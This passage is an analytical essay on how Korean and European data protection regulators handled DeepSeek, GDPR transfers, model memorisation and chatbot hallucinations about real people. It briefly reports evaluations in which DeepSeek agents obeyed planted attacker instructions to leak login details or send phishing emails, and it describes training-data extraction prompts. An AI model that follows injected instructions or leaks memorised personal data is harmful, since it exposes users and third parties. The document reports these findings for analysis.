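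European regulators also treated storing data in China as a problem in itself. The Garante based its finding on security solely on the servers' location. Any Chinese company that stores its users' data in China would fail the same test, however carefully it protected them. Poland's warning relied partly on the powers of the Chinese state, which DeepSeek does not control.

American chatbots also send Europeans' data abroad. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance, but European regulators did not respond with a general block on American online services. Christakis and Raj add that restricting DeepSeek may strengthen Europe's dependence on American AI. That would help the Chinese company's American competitors, whether or not the regulator intended it.

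In February 2025, after several governments had banned DeepSeek from official devices, China's Foreign Ministry accused them of overstretching national security and politicising trade and technology. In April the ministry said the state does not, and never would, tell companies to collect or store data illegally, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea accuses China's DeepSeek of transferring data without consent* (2025).

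The ministry's denial does not address the regulators' main worry, that companies could be legally ordered to hand over data. According to Romano, China's data protection law allows the state to override a person's consent and leaves the government with powers to access all data that companies hold. A Chinese official could therefore obtain a European's chats without anyone breaking Chinese law. However, no regulator produced evidence that this had happened.

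The best reply to the charge of pretext is that regulators had already acted against ChatGPT. In 2023 the Garante used the same article of the GDPR against OpenAI, an American company, as it later used against DeepSeek. Two of its complaints were also the same, that the company gave people too little information and had no adequate legal ground for using their data. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million weeks before it wrote to DeepSeek. The Replika order was also against an American company. Japan's PPC had warned OpenAI, and the PIPC had fined it, before either regulator dealt with DeepSeek.

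When the PIPC presented the results of its inspection of DeepSeek in April 2025, its head of investigations, Nam Seok, acknowledged that ChatGPT and other AI services also send data abroad. He said the difference was that "DeepSeek failed to inform users or obtain permission", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). The PIPC found that data had gone to four companies in China and the United States, so its objection was not limited to Chinese recipients. It also treated training on users' questions as normal in the industry, but objected that DeepSeek, unlike its competitors, gave users no way to refuse.

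This evidence clears the privacy regulators of most of the charge. The location of OpenAI's servers was not among the Garante's four main concerns about ChatGPT in 2023, so DeepSeek's Chinese origin seems to have added a complaint. But the order against DeepSeek would have stood without that complaint, because the company also had no EU representative, had an inadequate privacy policy and had not answered the regulator's main questions. OpenAI also had a much quicker route back to the Italian market because it negotiated, whereas DeepSeek denied that the law applied.

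The Navy and Australia openly gave security as the reason for their device bans, so they did not need privacy as a cover. The Navy cited the model's "origin", and Australia cited possible directions from a foreign government. India's finance ministry is the clearest exception to the focus on China, since it named ChatGPT alongside DeepSeek.

### The charge that privacy was too narrow

Christakis writes that regulators mostly debated DeepSeek's app and website, where the danger was that data would reach China. Running the open weights on a local machine removes that danger but not weaknesses in the model.

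His main evidence is an October 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI ran the weights on its own equipment, so the results did not depend on DeepSeek's servers. It tested how the models behaved as agents, able to take actions such as sending email, when they read text containing an attacker's instructions. The most robust DeepSeek model tried to pass a user's login details to the attacker in 37% of tests, compared with an average of 4% for the American models. Another DeepSeek model, V3.1, sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 sent none.

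CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and GPT-5 came out a few months after R1-0528, the most robust DeepSeek model in the tests. But WithSecure, a Finnish security company, also found that similar attacks succeeded more often against R1 (77% of the time) than against OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model (27%). R1 ranked 17th of the 19 models the company tested.

The results did not yet exist in January 2025, so privacy regulators could not have cited them. But their warnings gave the public an incomplete picture, because most were about what to type and where it would go. A small firm following this advice might have switched from DeepSeek's app to a local copy of the model, then connected that copy to its email. Its data would no longer have gone to China, but an attacker could still have tricked the model into leaking it.

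Luxembourg's CNPD was the exception, because it also advised against installing the model, though it did not explain why. Later research gave that advice some support. The security company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 weights, but it found modified versions by other developers that could run any code they contained when loaded. Another security company, HiddenLayer, noted that even the official version required users to turn on a setting that lets downloaded code run on their machine.

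## February 2025 to January 2026: what the orders achieved

South Korea's data protection authority, the PIPC, obtained more changes to DeepSeek's service than any other regulator, without first issuing a binding order. On 31 January 2025 it sent DeepSeek a letter similar to the one Italy's Garante had sent three days earlier. The PIPC asked who was responsible for users' data, what DeepSeek collected and why, how it used and stored the data, and whether it shared them. DeepSeek had no Korean office, so the PIPC emailed the letter to its headquarters in China.

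As well as seeking a reply from the company, the PIPC began running DeepSeek itself, with specialist institutions, to analyse what the service sent out during use, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*. The Garante had not done this. The PIPC also tried to reach the company through a Korean office in Beijing and exchanged information with the British, French and Irish authorities. On 7 February its officials still said they could not name any measures because they had not confirmed a specific risk.

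### A pause on downloads

DeepSeek named an agent in South Korea on 10 February and admitted that it had not paid enough attention to the country's law when it launched worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). Christakis and Raj date this admission to 31 January, which is probably too early, since the PIPC sent its letter only that day. By mid-February the PIPC had found through its own analysis that user data was reaching ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It expected the repairs to take a long time and recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service before making them. DeepSeek agreed, and the app was removed from Apple's and Google's South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February.

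The pause stopped only new downloads from those stores. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025) reported that anyone whose app store account was set to another country could still download the app. The PIPC could only urge these users not to type in personal information.

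The PIPC said a full ban "could be controversial before its liability is officially determined". That caution reflects the stricter conditions South Korean law sets for suspending the use of data.

Nam Seok, the PIPC's head of investigations, later said that DeepSeek had suspended downloads voluntarily and that the PIPC had imposed nothing. This is formally correct, but the PIPC had requested the suspension, was about to inspect DeepSeek and could penalise it, so the decision was not entirely free.

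### What the inspection found

The PIPC had taken about five months to inspect six large AI services the year before, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. It inspected DeepSeek in a little over nine weeks and published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had already fixed many of the problems by then.

| Finding | What DeepSeek did | What the PIPC recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, without consent or any mention in its privacy policy | Named the four companies in a new policy and let users refuse | Establish a legal ground for sending data abroad (corrective) |
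| Sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology | Stopped sending new prompts | Immediately delete the prompts already sent (corrective) |
| Published its privacy policy only in Chinese and English, without the required details on deletion, security and the privacy officer | Submitted a Korean policy on 28 March | Keep a Korean policy public (corrective) |
| Trained on prompts without letting users refuse | Added an opt-out on 17 March | Follow the PIPC's stricter protection measures for AI services (improvement) |
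| Barred children under 14 in its terms but did not check anyone's age | Added an age check | Find and delete any data from children under 14 (improvement) |
| Listed typing patterns among the data it collected | Said it had never collected them and removed the clause | No separate recommendation |
| Had security weaknesses | Fixed them during the inspection | Strengthen security across all its systems (improvement) |

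The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said that it used Volcano to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface, that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other business, and that the data would not be used for marketing. The PIPC replied that these purposes did not require sending everything a user typed. A prompt such as the question about Marco's lithium contains far more information than a phone model or a network address.

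The inspection found that DeepSeek had passed data to a cloud contractor without telling users, but it produced no evidence that TikTok or the Chinese government had used the data. This was less dramatic than the PIPC's statement in February that users' data had "leaked to ByteDance". Korea JoongAng Daily and Radio Free Asia report that DeepSeek stopped sending prompts on 10 April, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* gives 10 March.

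It is unclear how many people the transfers affected. According to Radio Free Asia, the PIPC estimated that data from about 1.5 million users may have gone abroad improperly in the month before the pause. The app had about 50,000 users a day, and 1.5 million is 30 times that number, so the estimate probably counts many people more than once. The true figure may still be similar, since the Associated Press's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) put the number of the app's smartphone users in South Korea at about 1.2 million in late January.

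### What DeepSeek had to do

The PIPC issues corrective recommendations for clear violations and improvement recommendations where a violation is uncertain but it still wants a change. Neither type is binding at first, but corrective recommendations would become a formal order if DeepSeek accepted them. The company then had 60 days to report what it had done about both types.

All three corrective recommendations concerned sending data abroad or informing users about it. The training opt-out, which changed what DeepSeek could do with people's questions, came before the findings and without an order. The PIPC also recommended that DeepSeek appoint a domestic representative. DeepSeek had already named an agent in February, so the PIPC apparently wanted a more formal arrangement.

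The app returned to the South Korean stores on 28 April, just over ten weeks after it had left. DeepSeek did not need the PIPC's approval and could decide for itself when it was ready. Its new policy had a section for South Korea and told users that their data would go to the four foreign companies unless they refused. The PIPC had made DeepSeek disclose the transfers and offer users a choice, but it had not stopped data from going to China.

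Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reported that the company had only "partially" accepted the recommendations. The main gap concerned the old prompts held by Volcano. A PIPC official said the regulator could not confirm their deletion until it received documents from DeepSeek.

The PIPC promised at least two follow-up checks. *Republic of Korea* (2025), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025, when the PIPC issued a finding on DeepSeek during the final of a competition for good government administration. The setting suggests that the PIPC considered the case a success, but it is weak evidence that Volcano deleted anything.

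Two weeks later the PIPC announced the results of a wider review of 108 orders and recommendations that companies and institutions had to carry out in the first half of 2025. They had carried out 103 of them or planned to. DeepSeek's 60 days ended in late June, so the review may have included it. But Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) mentions Meta, several insurers and three cloud providers without naming DeepSeek, and the PIPC was still checking three cases.

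### Europe gets a representative

DeepSeek started to adapt to European law soon after denying that the law applied to it. On 14 February 2025, 15 days after the Italian order, it published a privacy policy with a section for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The section gave a legal ground for each use of data and listed people's rights, two points on which the Garante had criticised the earlier policy. It also stated that DeepSeek stored data in China.

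DeepSeek still had no EU representative, which was the easiest breach to prove. On 21 May Greece's data protection authority ordered the company, in an interim ruling, to appoint one. A week later DeepSeek told the authority that it had appointed Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the authority closed that part of its investigation the next day. Nearly four months had passed since the Garante listed the same breach in its order.

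Christakis and Raj conclude that regulators may get faster results by enforcing clear duties with a specific remedy than by opening broad investigations. The Greek case supports this, although the duty was unusually easy to meet because DeepSeek could hire an outside firm and did not have to change how it handled personal data.

The appointment gave regulators and users a contact in the EU. It also weakened DeepSeek's original defence, because a company outside the EU must appoint a representative only if the GDPR applies to it.

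DeepSeek gave European users less control than it gave South Koreans. Its December 2025 policy allowed it to train on personal data, mostly on the ground of "legitimate interests". Europeans could use their general right to object, but the policy offered them no clear opt-out from training like the one the PIPC had obtained for South Koreans.

### Berlin turns to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply, so on 27 June the commissioner sent notices about the apps to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act.

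The notices described DeepSeek's app as illegal content and asked the companies to review it promptly and decide whether to block it in Germany. Berlin's authority coordinated with those of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, and informed the federal agency that supervises the Digital Services Act in Germany.

The Berlin commissioner had the same power to restrict processing that the Garante had used. But an order would have bound only DeepSeek, which had ignored the commissioner's request and was hard to punish from Germany. Apple and Google have large businesses in Europe and control how most people get apps onto their phones. If they had agreed, they could have removed the app from their German stores without DeepSeek's consent.

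Apple and Google did not agree, and the app was still in both German stores in January 2026. Legislators wrote Article 16 of the Digital Services Act with more obvious illegal content in mind, such as threats or counterfeit products. Christakis and Raj warn that notices like Berlin's leave private companies to judge complicated data protection disputes, and that national authorities could declare the same app illegal in some EU countries and take no action in others.

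Other European cases moved slowly. By late January 2026, Ireland's regulator had published nothing further about its letter of January 2025. The Italian order was still in force a year after the Garante adopted it, and the Garante had not publicly ended the investigation it opened the same day.

### Does a question typed to DeepSeek count as a "transfer"?

Berlin relied on Chapter V of the GDPR, which regulates transfers of personal data outside the EU. A transfer is normally lawful only if the European Commission has recognised the other country's protection as adequate, or if the sender provides safeguards that keep the protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and Berlin's commissioner found no "convincing evidence" that DeepSeek had provided such safeguards, pointing to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to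 obtain data and the lack of effective remedies for users.

Christakis and Raj argue that Chapter V does not cover the ordinary use of a chatbot. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021*, a transfer happens only when an organisation covered by the GDPR, acting as the exporter, sends or discloses data to another organisation outside the EU. When a woman in Berlin types a question into DeepSeek's app, her data goes straight to DeepSeek. She does not count as an exporter because the data is about her, and no second organisation is involved. In the EDPB's first example, a foreign company collects data directly from people in the EU, and this is not a transfer either.

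Berlin had a stronger case on DeepSeek's transfers to contractors, which its press release called "Chinese data processors". For those transfers, DeepSeek could be the exporter and a contractor such as Volcano Engine the importer, which fits the three-part test much better. The PIPC had shown that DeepSeek sent South Korean users' prompts to Volcano. DeepSeek said it had stopped doing so by April, more than two months before the Berlin notices, though the new policy for South Korea still listed three Chinese recipients of other data.

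If only the GDPR's general duties apply, DeepSeek can try to comply by improving its security, its explanations and its legal grounds. If Chapter V applies to everything users type, DeepSeek must also show that their data is protected from the Chinese state, which would be hard for any company to promise. Almost any online service that keeps its data in China would then be unlawful in Europe.

The narrower reading also has an awkward result, because it makes the rules stricter for a European intermediary than for the foreign company that ends up with the data. A German shop that sends its customers' questions to a Chinese chatbot company must satisfy Chapter V, while the same Chinese company may collect those questions directly without doing so. Regulators can reduce this gap by using other parts of the GDPR, as the Garante did with Article 32.

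### Why Seoul got more than Europe

Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's behaviour "selective engagement" and suggest three reasons for it. The PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, including an order to destroy AI models in the Kakao Pay case. South Korea had stricter rules on local representatives, and it may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European market.

The PIPC had fined Meta 21.6 billion won in November 2024, a few months before it wrote to DeepSeek. But Kakao Pay is a South Korean company and Meta has a large business in the country, whereas DeepSeek had no office there. When an online wiki's foreign operator refused to cooperate later in 2025, the PIPC could only refer it to law enforcement. The PIPC's reputation for enforcement may have helped, but it does not explain very well why the outcomes in Seoul and Rome differed, since the Garante had also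 just fined OpenAI.

The rules on representatives are an even weaker explanation. South Korea strengthened them in April 2025, after DeepSeek had named its agent and agreed to the pause. They also require a foreign company that has its own South Korean business unit to designate that unit as its representative, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek had one at the time.

Some direct evidence supports the commercial reason. On 27 March Ko Hak-soo, the PIPC's chair, said that DeepSeek "considers the Korean market important", according to Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws"* (2025). A company that needed a regulator's goodwill would naturally say this. Still, DeepSeek had told the Garante the opposite about Italy, and it took South Korean law seriously enough to rewrite its policy and add an opt-out.

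Timing may also have mattered. The Garante's letter arrived at the height of DeepSeek's sudden fame, when the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees. DeepSeek dealt with the PIPC about two weeks later, while also preparing its new policy for Europe. By then it had presumably found people to work on data protection.

The regulators also made different demands. The PIPC asked for disclosure, choice and deletion, all of which DeepSeek could provide while keeping its servers in China. Berlin asked the company to prove that data in China was as safe as data in Europe. DeepSeek had only one regulator to satisfy in South Korea, whereas an agreement with the Garante would not have bound the authorities in the other EU countries. A small company with limited legal staff had good reason to start with the market where an agreement was possible and would settle the matter.

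### Did the restrictions reduce use?

Christakis and Raj find that DeepSeek's use stayed low in the West and grew rapidly elsewhere, and they attribute the low Western use at least partly to regulation. Their most striking figure, a 960% rise in downloads within nine months of R1's release, comes from the CAISI evaluation of October 2025. The figure counts downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. It doesn't show how many people use the models, because one download may serve a single researcher or a company with a million customers, and automated systems may download the same model repeatedly.

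The figure is therefore little evidence about the app. Nor does it show that the orders failed, because they never covered copies that other people run. Christakis and Raj themselves describe a wider move towards Chinese open-weight models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up 17.1% of all model downloads from Hugging Face, slightly more than the 15.8% for models from American developers.

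Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share by country are more useful. The share reached 89% in China. Elsewhere it was 43% in Russia, 49% in Cuba and 56% in Belarus. It was also substantial in several African countries, such as Ethiopia at 18%, but small in North America and Europe. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in warning about Chinese AI, though the pattern is plausible.

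The same research offers explanations unrelated to privacy regulators. DeepSeek did best where American services were unavailable or restricted. Its chatbot was free, which mattered most where people could not afford a subscription, and some Chinese phones came with it installed or built in. People in Europe could easily use ChatGPT and its rivals instead. To separate the effect of an order from these causes, researchers would have to compare Italy with similar countries that did not restrict the app, as economists did when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Christakis and Raj do not make that comparison.

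South Korean figures from before and after the first official actions offer a better, though rough, test. The news site Bloomingbit reported estimates of the app's daily users from Mobile Index, a measurement service:

| Date in 2025 | Daily users in South Korea | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 191,556 | Peak, the day after the fall in technology shares |
| 29 January | 132,781 | No action yet by the PIPC |
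| 30 January | 96,751 | The day before the PIPC's letter |
| 4 February | 74,688 | Ministries and companies were blocking the app |

Use of DeepSeek fell by half in two days, before the PIPC had written to the company, and by 61% within a week. The download pause began 11 days later, so it cannot have caused the fall. Bloomingbit blamed the blocks by ministries and companies, and fears about data collection. Those fears may have contributed from the start, but the speed of the first drop also suggests that many people tried a famous new app once and lost interest.

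Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reported that ChatGPT's weekly mobile users in South Korea rose over the same weeks, from about 1.5 million at the turn of the year to 2.03 million in the first full week of February and 2.09 million in the next. The newspaper attributed this to distrust of DeepSeek. But most of the increase came before the pause, and publicity around DeepSeek may have drawn new people to chatbots in general.

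Downloads of DeepSeek's app also fell in China, where none of these restrictions applied. By July 2025 the monthly average was down more than 72% from about 81 million in the first quarter, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. The newspaper linked the decline to delays in releasing R2, the expected successor to R1, and to complaints about quality. Users in Europe and South Korea had the same reasons to leave.

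## How far data protection law reaches into the model itself

None of the regulators' measures against DeepSeek changed R1. Italy's Garante restricted only the hosted service. South Korea's PIPC obtained a training opt-out, which lets users keep their future questions out of training but removes nothing from existing models. To act on the model itself, a regulator needs a legal reason to treat a file containing billions of numbers as covered by data protection law.

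### Does a model contain personal data?

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner, the HmbBfDI, concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models store no personal data. Its argument starts with how the models handle text. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than words. The name "Mia Müller" becomes four tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's parameters to better predict which token comes next. The finished model has learned that "Mü" is often followed by "ller", or in other contexts by "he" to form "Mühe", the German word for effort, but it has no entry for Mia Müller that anyone could look up.

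The commissioner compared these tokens with items the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Unlike a fragment of a name, each of those leads to a particular person or to something a person owns.

Researchers had already made models reproduce training text, but the commissioner gave this little weight. A model can produce a true statement by chance, and researchers can confirm that it copied the statement only by checking the original training data, which companies rarely publish. Under the Court's case law, a person counts as identifiable only if they can be identified by lawful means that do not take disproportionate time, money or labour. The commissioner thought attacks on models might fail this test and might even break German law.

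If the commissioner was right, people could not demand that a company erase their data from a model, and a firm could lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully. The commissioner still accepted that training must comply with the GDPR, and that people have the right to access, correct or erase their data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of models in 2023, comparing them to statistical reports.

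The main difficulty for this view is evidence that models memorise training text. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to produce training text, and the researchers collected more than 10,000 different passages for about $200 in fees. They needed a huge collection of web text to confirm the matches, but someone who finds their own phone number in a chatbot's answer can recognise it without the training data.

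Researchers have extracted training data from every relevant pre-trained language model, according to Pesch (2025), a law professor in Erlangen. She made the claim in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, her response to a consultation by Germany's federal data protection commissioner, and added that a simple question beginning "Who is" can be enough to extract such data from a chatbot. The law firm Vischer (2024) described the prompt as the key that identifies the person, and concluded that the law's reach into the model depends on whether anyone is likely to use that key in a given application.

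Hamburg's data protection authority may no longer hold its original view. According to Pesch, who cites two independent sources, the commissioner expressly abandoned it at a 2025 court hearing in Cologne about Meta's AI training.

### The EDPB's test for anonymity

Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB for a common position in September 2024 because national authorities disagreed. In response, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December. National authorities should take "utmost account" of it when they investigate, but they still have to judge each model separately.

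The EDPB accepted that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data without containing any readable record of it, because information can relate to a person however it is encoded. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training text, the likelihood is "insignificant" both that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model and that someone could obtain it, deliberately or by accident, by asking the model questions. The assessment must take into account all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

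Suppose DeepSeek had trained a model on the question from Bologna about Marco's lithium. It contains no surname and would probably never lead anyone to him. A forum post that gives someone's full name, home town and diagnosis might identify that person, and one such post would be enough to stop the model from counting as anonymous.

Whether a model counts as anonymous also depends on who can use it. An authority may expect less testing of a model that only a company's employees can use than of one open to the public. A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never be anonymous, because its purpose is to provide information about that person.

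The company has to prove its claim by documenting, for example, how it chose its sources, what it filtered out and which attacks it tried on the model. A successful test shows only that the model resists the attack tested. If the authority cannot confirm from these documents that the company took effective measures, it can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance without extracting anyone's data from the model. The Garante's cases against OpenAI and DeepSeek also relied largely on what the companies had failed to document or explain.

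This test is particularly hard to meet for open weights. The EDPB noted that measures applied to a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain data by questioning the model, but may not protect against someone who has direct access to it. Anyone can download R1, run it without DeepSeek's filters and attack it for as long as they like. If R1 does contain personal data, an Italian company that runs it on its own servers needs a legal ground for using that data, in addition to one for using its customers' questions.

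### When the training was unlawful

The Irish regulator also asked what happens to a model if its maker had no legal ground for using personal data in training. The EDPB's answer depends on who runs the model afterwards and whether personal data remains in it.

If a company both trained and runs a model that still holds personal data, an order about the training can also affect the service. A company ordered to delete the data cannot keep using it in its chatbot. Even without an order, unlawful training can count against the company when it claims a "legitimate interest" in running the model.

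A company that runs another company's model has to make appropriate checks on how the maker trained it. It should ask, for example, where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found an infringement. The checks should be more thorough when the risk to the people whose data went into training is greater. This contradicts Hamburg's 2024 view that only the maker is responsible for unlawful training.

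An Italian company that wants to offer R1 would therefore have to consider the Garante's finding that DeepSeek breached Article 6, which covers the legal grounds for processing personal data. That finding is a warning sign, but it was based on the chatbot's privacy policy and does not settle whether R1's training was lawful.

If a maker breaches the GDPR in training a model but then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers the model's operation, and the breach does not make that operation unlawful. The law still covers what users type into the model, and regulators can still punish the maker for the training.

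This last rule gives companies a reason to remove personal data from their models, but it also lets a company collect data without a legal ground, train a model on it, remove all the personal data from the model and continue to sell it. A regulator that considered this unjust would have to use its powers over the original training.

The EDPB says regulators can fine a company, temporarily limit its use of the data and order it to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing only that part is not possible, they can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator may consider how serious the breach was, how much personal data it involved and whether a milder remedy, such as retraining the model, would be enough. National law can go further. The EDPB noted that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data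 processed in breach of the rules.

### A crime that never happened

The Hamburg commissioner and the EDPB agreed that people have rights over what a chatbot says about them, even though they disagreed about whether the law applies to the model itself. The GDPR's duty of accuracy is therefore the most direct way to regulate model behaviour through data protection law.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder a third, and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children (Euronews, 2025), which would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him.

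In March 2025 the campaign group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The complaint relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.

ChatGPT's answer was clearly personal data because it named and described a living man, and false information about someone is still information about them. OpenAI was probably the controller, since it had decided how to train ChatGPT and how the service would answer.

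Whether OpenAI breached the duty is harder to say, because the GDPR judges accuracy by the purpose for which a company uses the data. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT exists to produce plausible text and that it warns users about mistakes. noyb disagrees that a warning is enough. The EDPB's ChatGPT task force took much the same view in its May 2024 report, reasoning that users are likely to treat the answers as fact whether or not they are accurate.

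When a user asks who someone is, the only sensible purpose is to find out, and a false answer defeats it. Purpose would matter more if the user had asked for a crime novel about a man with Holmen's name. Nobody would expect the novel to be accurate, though it could still harm him.

It is harder to say what counts as a reasonable step. Pesch points out that developers cannot reliably prevent such inventions, known as hallucinations, or even detect them. No chatbot could lawfully answer questions about people if the law required every statement about a person to be true. If the law required only what current technology allows, OpenAI might comply even if its chatbot still told someone that Holmen was a murderer. No European regulator appears to have decided where the duty lies between these two positions.

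Such cases are also hard to prove. The Decoder, a news site about AI, put the question to ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the false story. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off at the time and that other accounts could produce a similar answer, but it published no evidence of this. A chatbot may give different people different answers, so such complaints are much harder for a small authority to check than a gap in a privacy policy.

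The Holmen complaint was noyb's second of this kind. In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for Max Schrems, noyb's founder, according to IAPP (2024). OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

Neither complaint is known to have led to a decision. Because OpenAI now has an Irish subsidiary, Ireland's regulator would normally lead on both. noyb named OpenAI's American company as the respondent in the Norwegian complaint, perhaps to keep the case in Norway.

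### Why one fact is hard to change

The rights to correction and erasure were designed for records. A bank that has the wrong birth date for a customer can find the entry and change it. ChatGPT's training data probably contained nothing about Holmen committing murder, so OpenAI had no false entry to delete. Pesch notes that a model can also invent information about people who do not appear in its training data, because it continues a sentence plausibly whether or not it has any facts. heise online recalls a similar case in which a chatbot confused a court reporter with the cases he covered and presented him as a criminal.

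When a model has learned a person's birth date from its training text, many parameters together make that date more likely than another in an answer, and the same parameters help produce unrelated answers. The Hamburg commissioner therefore considered it impossible to adjust particular parameters without putting the whole model at risk. As an example, the commissioner cited an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic strengthened the feature that represents the Golden Gate Bridge in one of their models. The chatbot then kept talking about the bridge in answers to unrelated questions.

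The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic turned the feature up very high. Other researchers have altered specific facts in language models with much smaller changes. Pesch also disputes companies' claims that data cannot be removed from a model, though she calls removal laborious. But she warns that removing some data can make the remaining data easier to extract, so protecting one person may expose others.

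A company that receives a complaint like Holmen's has four main options:

| Method | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model without the person's data | Every parameter, from the start | Costs about as much as the original training and does not prevent inventions |
| Train the model further or edit it | Some of the parameters | May spoil other answers, or work for one wording of the question and fail for another |
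| Filter the prompts or answers | Nothing inside the model | May hide true information and affect people with the same name |
| Let the model search the web before answering | The text it bases the answer on | Works only when the search is on and finds reliable pages |

Retraining a model to resolve one complaint would be far out of proportion, because even DeepSeek's unusually cheap V3 cost millions of dollars to train, and a large service could receive thousands of requests a year.

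A much cheaper option is a filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt or the model's draft answer and blocks or replaces it. A filter that only looks for a name blocks everything about that person, including facts they would like others to find. A more selective filter has to recognise a false claim about the person in whatever words the model uses, without blocking a news report that the claim is false.

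ChatGPT no longer gives the false story when someone asks about Holmen, and noyb attributes the change to web search. Search helps him more than a filter would because users can get a true answer. But it changes only the text ChatGPT works from, not the model, which might still produce a false story about him without search.

For someone in Holmen's position, ChatGPT's answers to other people probably matter more than its parameters. Pesch accepts that a filter may adequately protect a person's interests in some cases, and the EDPB includes output filters among the measures that regulators can take into account. But filters work only for hosted services like ChatGPT. DeepSeek cannot add one to copies of R1 that are already on other people's computers.

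### Orders to delete a model

South Korea's PIPC has gone further than European regulators. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to erase a model built on unlawfully transferred data. Kakao Pay, a South Korean payment app, had sent Alipay the data of 40 million users without proper notice or consent, and Alipay had used it to calculate "NSF scores" for Apple, according to IAPP. The PIPC also imposed fines totalling 8.3 billion won.

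NSF usually stands for "non-sufficient funds", so the scores presumably estimated whether a customer would be able to pay. A model like that does one narrow job with structured data about known customers. It is far easier to trace to an unlawful source than a language model trained on much of the web, and deleting it harms fewer innocent people. The case is therefore a clear precedent for deletion but a weak guide to what a regulator would do with ChatGPT or R1.

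The PIPC's treatment of DeepSeek three months later supports this reading, because the regulator asked the company to delete stored prompts but not any model.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has occasionally ordered companies to delete algorithms as well as data. In 2021, for example, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. IAPP wrote in 2025 that European authorities had so far concentrated on the underlying data. Even the Garante, which found fault with OpenAI's legal basis for training, did not order the company to delete a model.

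Deletion works best when one company keeps the model on its own servers, as with Alipay's scores. It works less well for R1, because other people already hold copies.

### What the law may soon allow

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified when coded data count as personal. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with a code in place of each commenter's name, and only the SRB had the list matching codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

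The Court held that an opinion is information about the person who expresses it, and that coded (pseudonymised) data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of identifying who wrote them, but they were still personal data for the SRB, which had to tell the commenters who might receive their comments.

An AI company could use this reasoning when it buys coded text for training. If the company cannot reasonably identify anyone in the text, the GDPR may not apply to it. But removing account numbers does little to anonymise chats in which people name themselves, their relatives and their illnesses. If a model trained on such chats later outputs their contents to someone who can identify the people in them, the data become personal again for that recipient.

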